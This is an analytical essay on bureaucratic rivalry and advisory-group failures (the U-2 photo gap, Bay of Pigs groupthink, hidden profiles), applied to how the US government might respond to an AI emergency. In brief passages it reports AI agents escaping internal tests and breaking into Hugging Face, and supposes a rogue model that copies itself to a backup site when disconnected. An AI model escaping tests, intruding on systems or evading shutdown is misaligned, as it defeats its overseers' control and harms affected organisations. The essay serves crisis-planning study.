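*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes 1994) tested the bargaining theory statistically in a case that should have favoured it. The US Navy has rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers, and the chief of naval operations, who comes from one of them, has great influence over what the navy buys. If an official's position determined policy, chiefs who were aviators should have bought more aircraft. Rhodes found no significant evidence that they did in the budgets for 1956 to 1988. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, said he had corrected his predecessors' overemphasis on aviation, but aircraft took an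 average of 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under him and 35.5 per cent under the previous three chiefs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shared ideas about how navies win wars explained changes in the fleet better than the chief's community did.

The budget result may not carry over to a crisis, because budgets take months to settle and other people have time to correct a biased chief. But Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, found something similar among advisers in international crises. Diplomats were as likely as defence officials to recommend aggressive action. Their jobs did affect what they knew and how certain they were, since some advisers specialised in an adversary's political intentions, which are hard to assess, and others in its military strength, which is easier. In an AI emergency, a general might sound surer about which servers the military could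 destroy than a scientist would about what the model would do next, and the president should not take that confidence as a sign that the general's plan is better.

The president's choice of advisers still matters a great deal. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how hawkish 1,134 Cold War decision-makers were. Leaders were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the leaders' own views.

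An official's agency seems to be a poor guide to what they will recommend, but quite a good guide to what they will know and which plans will be ready. Agencies probably have the most influence before the president starts paying attention and after the president decides.

### The quarrel over the U-2 flights

Allison used the search for the Cuban missiles as an example of agency rivalry causing delay. In the summer of 1962 the CIA flew a U-2 over Cuba about twice a month. On 29 August a flight photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles of the type that had shot down the American pilot Gary Powers over the Soviet Union in 1960. On 9 September a U-2 flown by a pilot based in Taiwan was lost over China.

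In *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, Holland (2005) used declassified records to reconstruct what happened next. On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave the committee that planned the flights half an hour to answer three questions, including whether anybody involved might want to provoke an incident. This offended the committee's members, but the suspicion was not absurd, because in August the CIA's director, John McCone, had suggested staging a fake provocation against the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro.

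McCone was also one of the few senior officials who suspected that the Soviets would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He was on his honeymoon in France, so his deputy, Marshall Carter, represented the CIA at a meeting with Bundy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that evening. Rusk was negotiating over Berlin and feared an international outcry if Cuba's defences brought down a plane. Carter, whom both men outranked, agreed to replace one long flight over the island with four safer ones. Two would stay outside Cuban airspace and two would briefly cross parts of central and eastern Cuba, so none would photograph the west. The CIA also called off flights when forecasters expected clouds to cover more than a quarter of the sky, so the four flights took until 7 October.

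Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 or 18 September. On 4 October McCone, now back in Washington, complained to a committee chaired by Robert Kennedy that no one had photographed the western end of the island for over a month. The officials then argued about whether anyone had restricted the flights, since there was no written order. The CIA had stopped requesting flights it expected the White House to refuse, so Bundy could later say that the president had approved every request.

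Government AI testers could easily stop asking for access to a model if they expect a developer or the White House to refuse, and the president would then never learn that there was something to approve. A written record of what the testers wanted, including requests they dropped, would help.

The flight that found the missiles took place on 14 October. Allison blamed the ten-day delay after 4 October on a struggle between the CIA and the Air Force. The Air Force argued that such dangerous flights needed military control, and the CIA replied that its own U-2s were better. Krasner blamed this quarrel for only the first five days, up to 9 October, and blamed an engine failure and bad weather for the other five.

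Holland's account gives the quarrel an even smaller role. The State Department won a delay until 9 October so that officials could study alternatives to the U-2. The White House then moved the flight to the Air Force because a cover story about an ordinary military pilot would be slightly more believable if the plane came down. Air Force Magazine (2005) also attributes the change to Kennedy's fear of another Powers affair. The Air Force pilot, Major Richard Heyser, had to learn to fly the CIA's more powerful type of U-2. But the Council on Foreign Relations says bad weather kept him waiting for four days, so the training may have added little delay.

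A flight might have found the missiles as early as 18 September, 26 days before one did on 14 October. Sixteen of those days had passed before the 4 October meeting. Even if the CIA and the Air Force wasted all five days that Krasner counts against them, they caused only about a fifth of the delay. The restrictions of 10 September mattered much more, although clouds might also have spoiled an earlier flight.

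Historians disagree about whether any of this affected the outcome. Raymond Garthoff thought that finding the missiles a week or two sooner would not have changed the president's situation. Holland replies that the more important question is what would have happened if the Americans had found them later. By 20 October the CIA thought the San Cristóbal site could be fully ready to fire. After a further delay of a week or so, the Americans would have discovered missiles that were already usable, and Kennedy might not have had several days to consider a response. Krasner doubts that this would have ruled out a blockade, since the blockade's main effect was to show American resolve.

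Krasner seems right that a blockade would still have been possible, but Kennedy's advisers might have found it harder to recommend with missiles ready to launch. Holland's question is also better for AI planning, because the harm may be growing.

It is also unclear whether this was mainly a quarrel between agencies. Krasner thinks the restrictions reflected Kennedy's own wish for caution. The records partly support him, since Kennedy approved the new flight schedule on 11 September. But General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the crisis, believed nobody had ever made Kennedy fully aware of the restrictions.

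### Who could claim an AI emergency in Washington

In an AI emergency, at least seven parts of the American government could claim a role. The best public evidence of how the White House might divide the work is a leaked draft of an executive order from May 2026, described in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The draft gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It also built on testing agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The FBI, the Pentagon and the National Security Council (NSC) staff could also become involved through their ordinary duties.

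| Body | What its staff might know | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC staff | What all the other agencies have reported | Call meetings and put options to the president | Another White House office took over much AI policy in 2025 |
| CAISI | How the model performed in government tests | Ask the developer's engineers for help | The developer can refuse |
| CISA | Weak points in federal civilian networks | Order civilian agencies to fix or disconnect systems | Those orders do not bind private companies |
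| NSA | What foreign hackers are doing | Help trace a foreign attacker | Secrecy may prevent it from showing its evidence to engineers |
| FBI | Evidence from victims and suspects | Obtain warrants, seize servers and arrest people | Arrests do not stop a model that runs by itself |
| Treasury | Whether banks and payment systems are working | Impose sanctions and coordinate with banks | Probably little expertise in AI models |
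| Pentagon | Whether military networks are safe | Attack servers abroad and draw on by far the largest budget | An attack abroad could start a wider conflict |

Agencies with these roles could disagree over a single computer. If a suspect model were running on a rented server in Virginia, CISA's staff might want the owner to switch it off, FBI agents might want to copy its memory first, and NSA analysts might want to leave it running to see whom it contacted. All three requests would be reasonable, but the owner could not satisfy them all at once and might wait for the government to decide.

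The agency with the best technical knowledge might not make the decision. The Commerce Department's reassuring tests of one Anthropic model did not prevent the export controls of June 2026.

Much would depend on who drafted the paper that went to the president. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview about the administration's 2025 AI strategy, former White House adviser Dean Ball explains that when agencies' comments on a draft conflict, whoever "holds the pen" settles the conflict. Ball worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has no budget or formal power of this kind. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was running both the NSC and the State Department, reorganised the council, and the science office inherited almost everything related to AI. Ball thought this made his office stronger inside the White House but weaker with the departments, because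 the NSC was no longer pressing them alongside it.

He also recalled that officials sent him recommendations without any of the background and gave him two hours to approve them. In an acute emergency, there might be even less time. An official who has not seen the evidence would have to choose between approving an option blindly and delaying the response.

Ball did not see much fighting over turf himself. He thought a bigger staff would have made it more likely, since a biosecurity team and a biotechnology team in the same office might spend much of their time arguing over who handled which issues. His office had perhaps 25 or 30 people when he left. Its small size may have limited disputes, but would also leave few people to work through the night in a crisis.

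### Claude Mythos and the cancelled order

The government faced some of these problems at a slower pace when it responded to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find weaknesses in computer systems. Officials knew about the model in February 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which relays reporting by Politico. By the time Anthropic released it in April, they were worried about the danger to critical infrastructure and national security. Senior officials then met privately several times with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

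Three camps formed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wanted little regulation so that American companies could stay ahead of China. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, wanted more control to keep dangerous capabilities away from rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favoured a voluntary system in between. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was trying to find something acceptable to both industry and government.

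The draft order was close to the middle position. Developers could choose to let the government examine powerful models before release, and the NSA would lead secret tests to decide which models qualified. CISA would order improvements to federal civilian networks. The Treasury would run a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, an odd choice given that CISA already existed. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest this may have reflected Bessent's large personal role in AI policy. The draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

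On 20 May the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying in. Sacks had telephoned President Trump that morning without telling the officials who had worked on the order. He reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could become compulsory, slow American companies down and help China. Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it." An official told Politico that the talks were back at the beginning.

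Krasner's theory explains this better than Allison's bargaining model does. Sacks no longer held the job that had given him authority over AI policy, but the president listened to him, and one call undid months of negotiation among officials who did have such authority. The episode also exposes a weakness in Krasner's reassurance that presidents can control their agencies. Trump controlled the outcome, but the departments still had no agreed division of labour.

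Sacks's objections had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day review before release would be a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, and that a voluntary scheme can become the model for a compulsory one. They also doubt that CAISI had the staff to examine every model, since companies had recently released six in three months. But Sacks made his case when nobody who disagreed had a chance to respond.

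Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the White House would have to improvise when a serious AI cyberattack came. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The order might not have prevented the break-in, because it dealt mainly with models awaiting release and the agents escaped from an internal test. But it could have clarified which officials OpenAI should call.

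### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a new body, the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group answers to Trump and Wiles. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

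No law gives the Force its own authority, and it has no budget, but it might still have influence. Kennedy created ExComm without an act of Congress, and it had influence because he listened to it and its members could give orders to their own departments. The Force's leaders could also give orders to their own departments, but they would have to ask for help from agencies that none of them runs: Commerce for model tests, Homeland Security for orders to civilian agencies, the Treasury for help with the banks, and the FBI for search warrants.

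Ferguson's position is also awkward. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped from tests. An executive asked to tell the Force everything about a new escape would be talking to the head of an agency that might later penalise the company. The Force could reduce the problem by keeping Ferguson out of emergency discussions with companies the FTC is investigating.

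The Force had held its first meeting by mid-October, according to the web address of *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026).

On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters attributed the deadline to the task force. These steps carry out the voluntary accord that developers signed with Trump in September. They may make an emergency less likely, but the task force has not published a plan for handling one.

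### When rivalry helps

Competition between agencies is most useful when they are trying to find out what is true. Bendor and Hammond give the example of the US Navy's Polaris missile project, in which several teams worked separately on the same essential component. If each of *n* independent teams has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose CAISI, the NSA and a Pentagon laboratory each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous fault in a model. If they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is about 94 per cent (1 − 0.4³). If all three rely on the same test results from the developer, that chance may be barely above 60 per cent.

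Extra teams also raise more false alarms. If three teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of judging a harmless model dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is about 27 per cent. Somebody therefore has to compare the teams' evidence, and letting any single agency shut a model down could lead to expensive shutdowns of harmless models.

Research on real governments reaches a similar conclusion. Tyler Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War*, which Mastro (2025) discusses in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, traces many leaders' miscalculations to how their security institutions are structured. Jost argues that leaders do better when agencies can easily share information and challenge what other agencies report.

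In September 1962 American officials failed to make use of a valuable disagreement. McCone thought the Soviets might be bringing nuclear missiles into Cuba, while most of the government's experts on the Soviet Union thought they would not take the risk. A flight over western Cuba could have tested both views, but the officials who doubted McCone also distrusted his motives, and they cut back the flights. Rivalry between agencies later helped to correct this mistake. Sam Halpern, a CIA officer, feared that the White House would dismiss a request from his own agency, so he and his colleagues showed their evidence about San Cristóbal to the new Defense Intelligence Agency and let it ask for the flight.

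Rivalry over who should act is much harder to defend. While two agencies argue about which may order a shutdown, neither is learning anything about the model. If the damage were doubling every three days, it would roughly triple during a five-day argument.

A president could let several agencies examine the evidence at once while giving one official the power to order urgent steps. That official would need to hear objections before acting, preferably through a process such as multiple advocacy, in which a neutral official makes sure each side can make its case. The official in charge might give the FBI 20 minutes to copy the memory of the server in Virginia, then have the owner disconnect the server unless the NSA could say what it expected to learn by waiting.

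## How small advisory groups suppress or waste disagreement

An official in charge of an emergency can weigh only the objections that somebody raises. In many crisis meetings, people with doubts have kept quiet, or have spoken up and been ignored. The best-known explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when a close group's drive to agree keeps it from looking realistically at alternatives.

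### Janis's causal chain

Janis, in *Groupthink*, compared American disasters, such as the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two successes, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He came to see groupthink as a process in which certain conditions produce symptoms that lead to bad decisions. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out each step.

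Janis thought groupthink required cohesion, meaning that members value one another and want to belong, but that cohesion alone did not cause it. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is isolated from outsiders, its leader signals a preference early, its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs, or it has no settled method for examining options. Stress also raises the risk, particularly when members see little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

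Janis argued that under these conditions, members support one another to stay calm and keep their self-respect. Open disagreement would remind them that they might be making a terrible mistake, so they avoid it, often without noticing.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume they are in the right. They explain away warnings and see their opponents as too weak, stupid or evil to deal with. They put pressure on doubters, censor their own doubts and take silence for agreement. Some become what Janis called "mindguards," who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

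The resulting decisions have predictable defects. The group considers only a few options, often two, and does not reconsider its preferred option when new risks appear. It consults few experts, pays most attention to facts that support its plan, and does not prepare for the plan to fail.

Janis thought these people had lost their doubts because they had come to believe in the plan. He did not think they were afraid to speak, since he expected members of a close group to feel secure enough to say what they liked. Much of the later argument about groupthink concerns whether he was right about this.

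### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them. Kennedy asked afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?", and Janis started from that question.

Janis found nearly all his symptoms of groupthink in Kennedy's meetings on the Bay of Pigs invasion. The advisers thought they could hide the American role even after the press began reporting the plan. None of them questioned the CIA's belief that a few old bombers could destroy Castro's air force. Kennedy asked sceptical questions, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once without asking whether anybody else shared it. When Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion, Kennedy went on to the next item. At the most important meeting, he asked each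 person to vote for or against but passed over Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide he knew had misgivings.

Other doubts never reached the meetings. Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push his objections further. Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials, including his deputy, Chester Bowles. Bowles had written in a memo on 31 March that the government should not go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop." Teaching American History in Maryland, a programme for schools, has reprinted part of the memo.

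Documents released since then make the group look less united than Janis thought. According to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, Kennedy asked twice in early February whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba, and said he wanted to hear about any that remained. McGeorge Bundy told him on 8 February that the CIA and the Pentagon were enthusiastic about the plan and that the State Department was much less so. Kennedy then sent it back for revision several times.

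It is unclear who supported the plan on 4 April, when Fulbright spoke. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to its published records, describes Kennedy's other advisers as in favour. But according to General Gray's notes of the meeting, Rusk also opposed it. The notes don't settle the matter, because Gray wrote them up on 9 May, when few people would have minded being on record as an opponent.

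Schlesinger's dissent was also milder than Janis suggests. Kennedy asked for his opinion after the 4 April meeting, and Schlesinger replied the next day in a long memo. He correctly warned that the world would hold the United States responsible and that the evidence for an uprising was inconclusive. But he also called the arguments for going ahead powerful, and concluded only that the risks of the operation "slightly outweigh" the risks of abandoning it. Kennedy could reasonably have read this as a close call.

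### Kramer's political explanation

About 25 years after Janis published his theory, Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist at Stanford, re-examined the case using declassified records, oral histories and memoirs. He concluded that the wish to preserve a close group had mattered much less than Janis believed. In Kramer's view, Kennedy judged the options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid a loss that would damage his reputation.

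The State Department's records support this rather well. If Kennedy cancelled the invasion, he would have to disband the exiles, and his opponents could accuse him of throwing away the last good chance to remove Castro. If he invaded openly, he would face condemnation abroad. So he kept asking for an operation that was large enough to succeed but still small enough for the United States to deny its involvement.

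On 11 March Kennedy turned down a landing near the town of Trinidad because it would expose the American role. Four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs instead, partly because the exiles' bombers could appear to be flying from its airstrip. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought Trinidad was the better site and warned that few Cubans could reach the Bay of Pigs to help. On 16 April Kennedy postponed the air strikes planned for the morning of the landing, again to hide American involvement. The next day Castro's remaining planes sank two of the exiles' ships.

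A drive for agreement would not explain these changes, since Kennedy was overruling the people who had planned the operation.

Kramer's argument is weaker on why Kennedy thought the operation could succeed. Defeat was the worst political outcome, so a president guided only by politics who knew the odds would probably have cancelled it. Some of the information Kennedy needed was available inside the government. According to the National Security Archive (2026), the CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had no evidence that large numbers of Cubans would join the invaders, and that its officials had misled the White House about the chances of success. The Joint Chiefs had given the Trinidad plan a "fair chance," which Gray, who led their review, later said had meant about 30 per cent.

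The oddest failure concerned the fallback if the landing went wrong. Kennedy liked the one in the Trinidad plan, in which defeated exiles would slip into the nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas. On 29 March he asked whether they could do the same from the Bay of Pigs. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, replied that they would have to withdraw by sea. Yet the official inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor found that belief in a guerrilla fallback had greatly influenced the president and his senior officials when they approved the plan. Either they did not take in Bissell's answer or somebody revived the hope afterwards.

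This fits the conclusion of Gleijeses (1995), a historian of American foreign policy, that the CIA and the White House mistakenly believed they understood each other. Someone could have cleared up the misunderstanding, without needing to be brave, just by asking Bissell to repeat his answer and making sure that Kennedy had heard it.

Kramer seems right about why Kennedy wanted the operation and why he kept weakening it. Janis's account better explains why so few advisers told him that these changes had made it less likely to succeed.

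### Testing the theory

Philip Tetlock carried out two of the best-known tests of Janis's groupthink theory. In 1979 he scored leaders' public statements from five of the crises Janis had studied. In the groupthink cases, leaders discussed the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more than in the other cases, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, they were no more hostile to their opponents. Public statements are an indirect measure of how leaders think, since a leader may think carefully in private and then give a simple speech to win support.

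In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues studied ten cases through historians' accounts. For each account they ranked a set of statements about how the group worked from least to most accurate, then compared the ranking with the patterns expected of groupthink and of careful decision-making. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that their results agreed with Janis on all seven of his original cases, but not with his suggestion that groupthink lay behind President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. That mission failed and eight Americans died, so a fairly careful group can still make a decision that ends in disaster.

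Tetlock and colleagues also tested the proposed causal links. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly associated with the drive to agree, but cohesion and stress were only weakly associated with it. Ten cases are very few for a statistical model with this many parts, and hindsight may have influenced the historians' accounts.

Herek, Janis and Huth scored the decision process in 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. More defects in the process were associated with worse outcomes for the United States and more international conflict. In 1996 Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow examined which of Janis's conditions were associated with such defects, and found that the leader's style and the group's habits mattered much more than short deadlines, stress and recent failures. Their 2010 book covers 39 foreign-policy decisions and also links the quality of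 the process to the results. These are correlations, and part of the link may exist because easy problems are easier both to discuss well and to solve.

Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies, most of which varied one or two of Janis's conditions for groupthink. Matie Flowers, for example, trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Groups with pushy leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. It made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers. In three other studies, close-knit groups censored themselves less, the reverse of what Janis's theory predicts.

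The table compares the two kinds of evidence on Janis's main conditions, based mostly on Esser's review.

| Condition | Historical cases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link at most | Mostly no effect or mixed results |
| Leader who signals a preference | One of the best predictors | Fewer facts and fewer options |
| No methodical procedure | Part of a strong link | Some support |
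| Isolation | One of the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
| Stress and short deadlines | Little or no link | Few studies, with mixed results |

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, judge the evidence for groupthink more harshly than Esser does. They count fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and find none that supports the theory's whole causal chain. They also note that few experiments produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause. A pushy leader clearly narrows the discussion, but the evidence that this makes the decision worse comes mostly from historical cases.

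Some of the case evidence for groupthink is weaker than it looks. Esser and a colleague counted signs of groupthink in the official report on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart and killed its crew. The signs became relatively more common in the last 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller object that any group will agree more as it nears a decision, whether or not the decision is good.

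The leader's behaviour and the group's procedures therefore look like the parts of the theory worth keeping. The finding on deadlines should be only mildly reassuring for anyone planning for an AI emergency. Most of Janis's cases were tense and few had a deadline of hours, so there was too little variation to learn much about the effects of extreme time pressure.

### Deference without agreement

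People can also go along with a leader while privately disagreeing. Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers had done this rather than talked themselves into the plan. Similarly, in Carrie Leana's experiment, one of those in Esser's review, groups whose leaders announced a solution early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with their group's choice less than members of other groups did.

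On the eve of the Bay of Pigs, deference kept two CIA officials from taking an objection to the president. Bissell and the agency's deputy director, Charles Cabell, protested when they heard that Kennedy had postponed the air strikes. Rusk explained the political reasons and offered to let them speak to Kennedy, but they decided there was no point. Both men thought the strikes mattered a great deal and could have phoned the one person able to restore them, so neither isolation nor a mindguard explains why they didn't.

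A president who asks advisers in private may hear objections they had withheld out of deference. Asking in private doesn't help with groupthink, because the advisers have come to believe in the plan and no longer have objections to share.

Deference seems the best description of a much more recent meeting, which the behavioural scientist Pantelis Solomou recounts in a column for the Cyprus Mail. On 26 February 2026 President Trump met his advisers in the White House Situation Room to decide whether to go to war with Iran. He asked each adviser in turn. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the risks, including the loss of munitions and the difficulty of securing the Strait of Hormuz, but offered no opinion. Vice President JD Vance, who had opposed the war for weeks, told Trump that it was a bad idea but that he would support it if Trump wanted it. Marco Rubio, who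 had mixed feelings, kept to a narrow technical point. Susie Wiles was worried about another war in the Middle East but did not think it her place to comment on a military decision in front of the others.

The war began two days later. According to Solomou, several of the plan's assumptions proved wrong within days, because Iran's government did not fall, no popular uprising followed and the strait was closed.

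Solomou thinks the advisers held back because they feared dismissal, because Trump's earlier gambles had succeeded, and because each expected somebody better placed to object. These explanations are plausible, but Vance did object clearly. He promised his support at the same time, which let Trump know he could ignore the objection without consequence. Caine's silence can be read more favourably, since many people think a general should explain the risks of a war and leave the choice to elected leaders. But somebody else then has to say whether the risks are worth taking.

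The account needs careful handling because Solomou gives no source for the quotations and attributes Caine's private opposition to unnamed colleagues. People who talk to reporters anonymously after a war has gone badly have a reason to claim that they, or the person they work for, had doubted it all along. Several sources who work for the same official may be repeating one story, and advisers who were keen on the war have less reason to talk. No recording or official minutes are public. The general course of the meeting is easier to believe than the reports of people's private thoughts, because others in the room could contradict a false version of what somebody said aloud. Historians of the Bay of Pigs, by contrast, have memos that Bowles and Schlesinger wrote before they knew the result.

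Solomou also writes that everyone's position was known before the meeting started. If Trump knew these positions too, he missed little when people stayed silent in the room, and a franker discussion might have led to the same decision.

### Groups that are too divided or too new

Advisers who disagree openly and at length can still serve a leader badly. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* (2016), use "polythink" to describe a group whose members have such different views of a problem and its solution that they cannot settle on a policy. They place it at the opposite end of a scale from groupthink, with good decision-making between the two. Its signs include leaks against colleagues, confused messages, compromises that satisfy nobody and sometimes no decision.

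President Obama's timetable for withdrawing from Iraq was a compromise. He had promised to withdraw in 16 months, some commanders wanted 23, and he settled on 19. That seems fairly harmless, because a timetable can be set anywhere between two proposals. There is no such midpoint when the decision is whether to disconnect a data centre, so divided advisers may do nothing while the damage doubles.

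Mintz and Wayne suggest measuring polythink by listing the options and criteria each adviser has in mind and checking how far the lists overlap. This would help because the symptoms they describe are less decisive. A group with polythink may consider few options, since members drop some to keep the argument manageable, and it may refuse to reopen old questions for fear of restarting a quarrel. Janis expected the same behaviour from groups that agreed too much, so a historian who sees a president choosing between two options can't tell from that alone which problem the group had.

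Advisers who have just begun working together don't yet know who may challenge whom or how the leader takes bad news, so they hold back and look to the leader for guidance. The political scientist Eric Stern called this "newgroup syndrome" in a chapter of *Beyond Groupthink* (1997), edited by 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius. He explored the idea through the Bay of Pigs invasion, which Kennedy approved less than three months after taking office.

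Janis blamed the silence in those meetings on the members' closeness, while Stern suggested that they didn't know each other well enough. If Stern is right, the same people should have become franker as they got used to each other, and by the missile crisis they had. But Kennedy had also changed how his meetings worked by then, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered more. A president who set up a special group for an AI emergency would probably seat cabinet members beside scientists and company executives they had never met.

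### Clues that nobody puts together

A group can also decide badly when everyone is willing to speak and nobody is trying to please the leader. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which groups of students chose among candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read only some of them, and the best candidate's strengths were scattered among the members so that each began with a poor impression of that candidate, an arrangement researchers call a hidden profile. More than 80 per cent of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter of the other groups did, although their members together had the same facts.

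In an invented example, three advisers must decide which of two data centres, North or South, is running a rogue AI agent. There are five equally strong clues.

| Clue | Points to | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use at North | North | All three |
| A strange login at North | North | All three |
| The agent needs a type of chip that only South has | South | The scientist |
| A suspicious payment for computers at South | South | The intelligence officer |
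| Somebody switched off an alarm at South | South | The company's engineer |

Each adviser knows the same two clues that point to North and a different clue that points to South, so all three arrive favouring North. Together they have three clues for South and only two for North.

Discussion may not correct the mistake. Suppose each adviser has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any clue they know. A clue that all three know will come up about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³), but a clue that only one knows will come up half the time. Everyone will see that South is likelier only if all three of the separate clues come up, which has a one in eight chance (0.5³). The advisers will probably agree on North, and may feel surer of it after hearing their own reasons repeated.

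In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which the facts needed to find the best answer are split among a group's members. Groups talked much more about facts that everyone already had than about facts that only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They did better when they discussed more of the facts that only one member had.

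Sharing every fact may still not be enough, because people tend to discount facts that go against their initial preference. The problem is also somewhat simpler in the experiments than in government, because the designers made sure that the scattered facts pointed to the right answer, whereas a real adviser's private information may be wrong.

### When few people in the room understand AI

No experiment has compared these failures in an AI emergency, but the most likely one seems to be that the group wastes what its few technical experts know. Donovan notes in *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness* that groups whose members have different expertise still dwell on what they have in common. In a meeting of cabinet members, that would be China, the banks and public opinion.

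Suppose an engineer knows that a suspect model copies itself to a backup site whenever it loses its connection. The engineer mentions this once. Nobody else can judge whether it is true or important, so the group goes back to discussing how Beijing will react. The group then recommends disconnecting the model, which triggers the copying.

Deference is probably the next most likely failure. An engineer who has never met the president may not want to repeat a point that the president has passed over, especially if the president has already called for a shutdown. Or the others may defer to the engineer because they can't tell a good technical argument from a bad one. Classic groupthink seems less likely among near-strangers, while polythink seems more likely if several experts in the room disagree about what the model can do.

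## How a leader chooses among options under time pressure

After advisers argue, the leader has to choose, often before anyone is sure of the facts. President Kennedy's recordings from the Cuban missile crisis are the fullest record of a leader doing this. But for decades most people knew the ExComm meetings through memoirs, especially Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969), a book the tapes contradict on several important points.

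### From an air strike to a blockade

At the first meeting, late on the morning of Tuesday 16 October 1962, Dean Rusk described two courses. The United States could bomb the missile sites without warning, or it could alert its allies and give Khrushchev time to back down. Robert McNamara said that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, and had to hit Cuba's airfields too. The group discussed a naval blockade mainly as a way to keep new missiles out after a strike.

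By the end of the meeting Kennedy had almost made up his mind. "We're certainly going to do number one," he says in the transcript published by the JFK Library, meaning a strike on the missiles. He had not settled how much else to bomb or whether to invade.

The blockade became an option of its own that evening. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, McNamara suggested searching ships for weapons, watching the missile sites permanently and threatening to attack the Soviet Union if anyone was about to launch the missiles. He admitted that this was not very attractive, but told his colleagues to "wait until you work on the others." He thought the missiles hardly changed the military balance and were "primarily a domestic political problem," because Kennedy had publicly promised to act if such weapons appeared in Cuba.

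McNamara also complained that nobody had thought through what would happen after a strike. He asked for a paper setting out each option and its likely consequences, including both views if the State and Defense departments disagreed. This request may have mattered as much as the blockade idea, since it gave the advisers a reason to keep working on alternatives that the president had barely considered.

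By Thursday night most of Kennedy's advisers had changed their minds. Kennedy dictated a note for himself recording that opinion had switched from a strike to a blockade, which would begin on Sunday night (excerpted in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*). The agreement broke down on Friday morning, when Bundy told the others that after a sleepless night he favoured an air strike and had told the president so. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) adds that Kennedy had privately asked Bundy to keep the strike option open while he was away campaigning.

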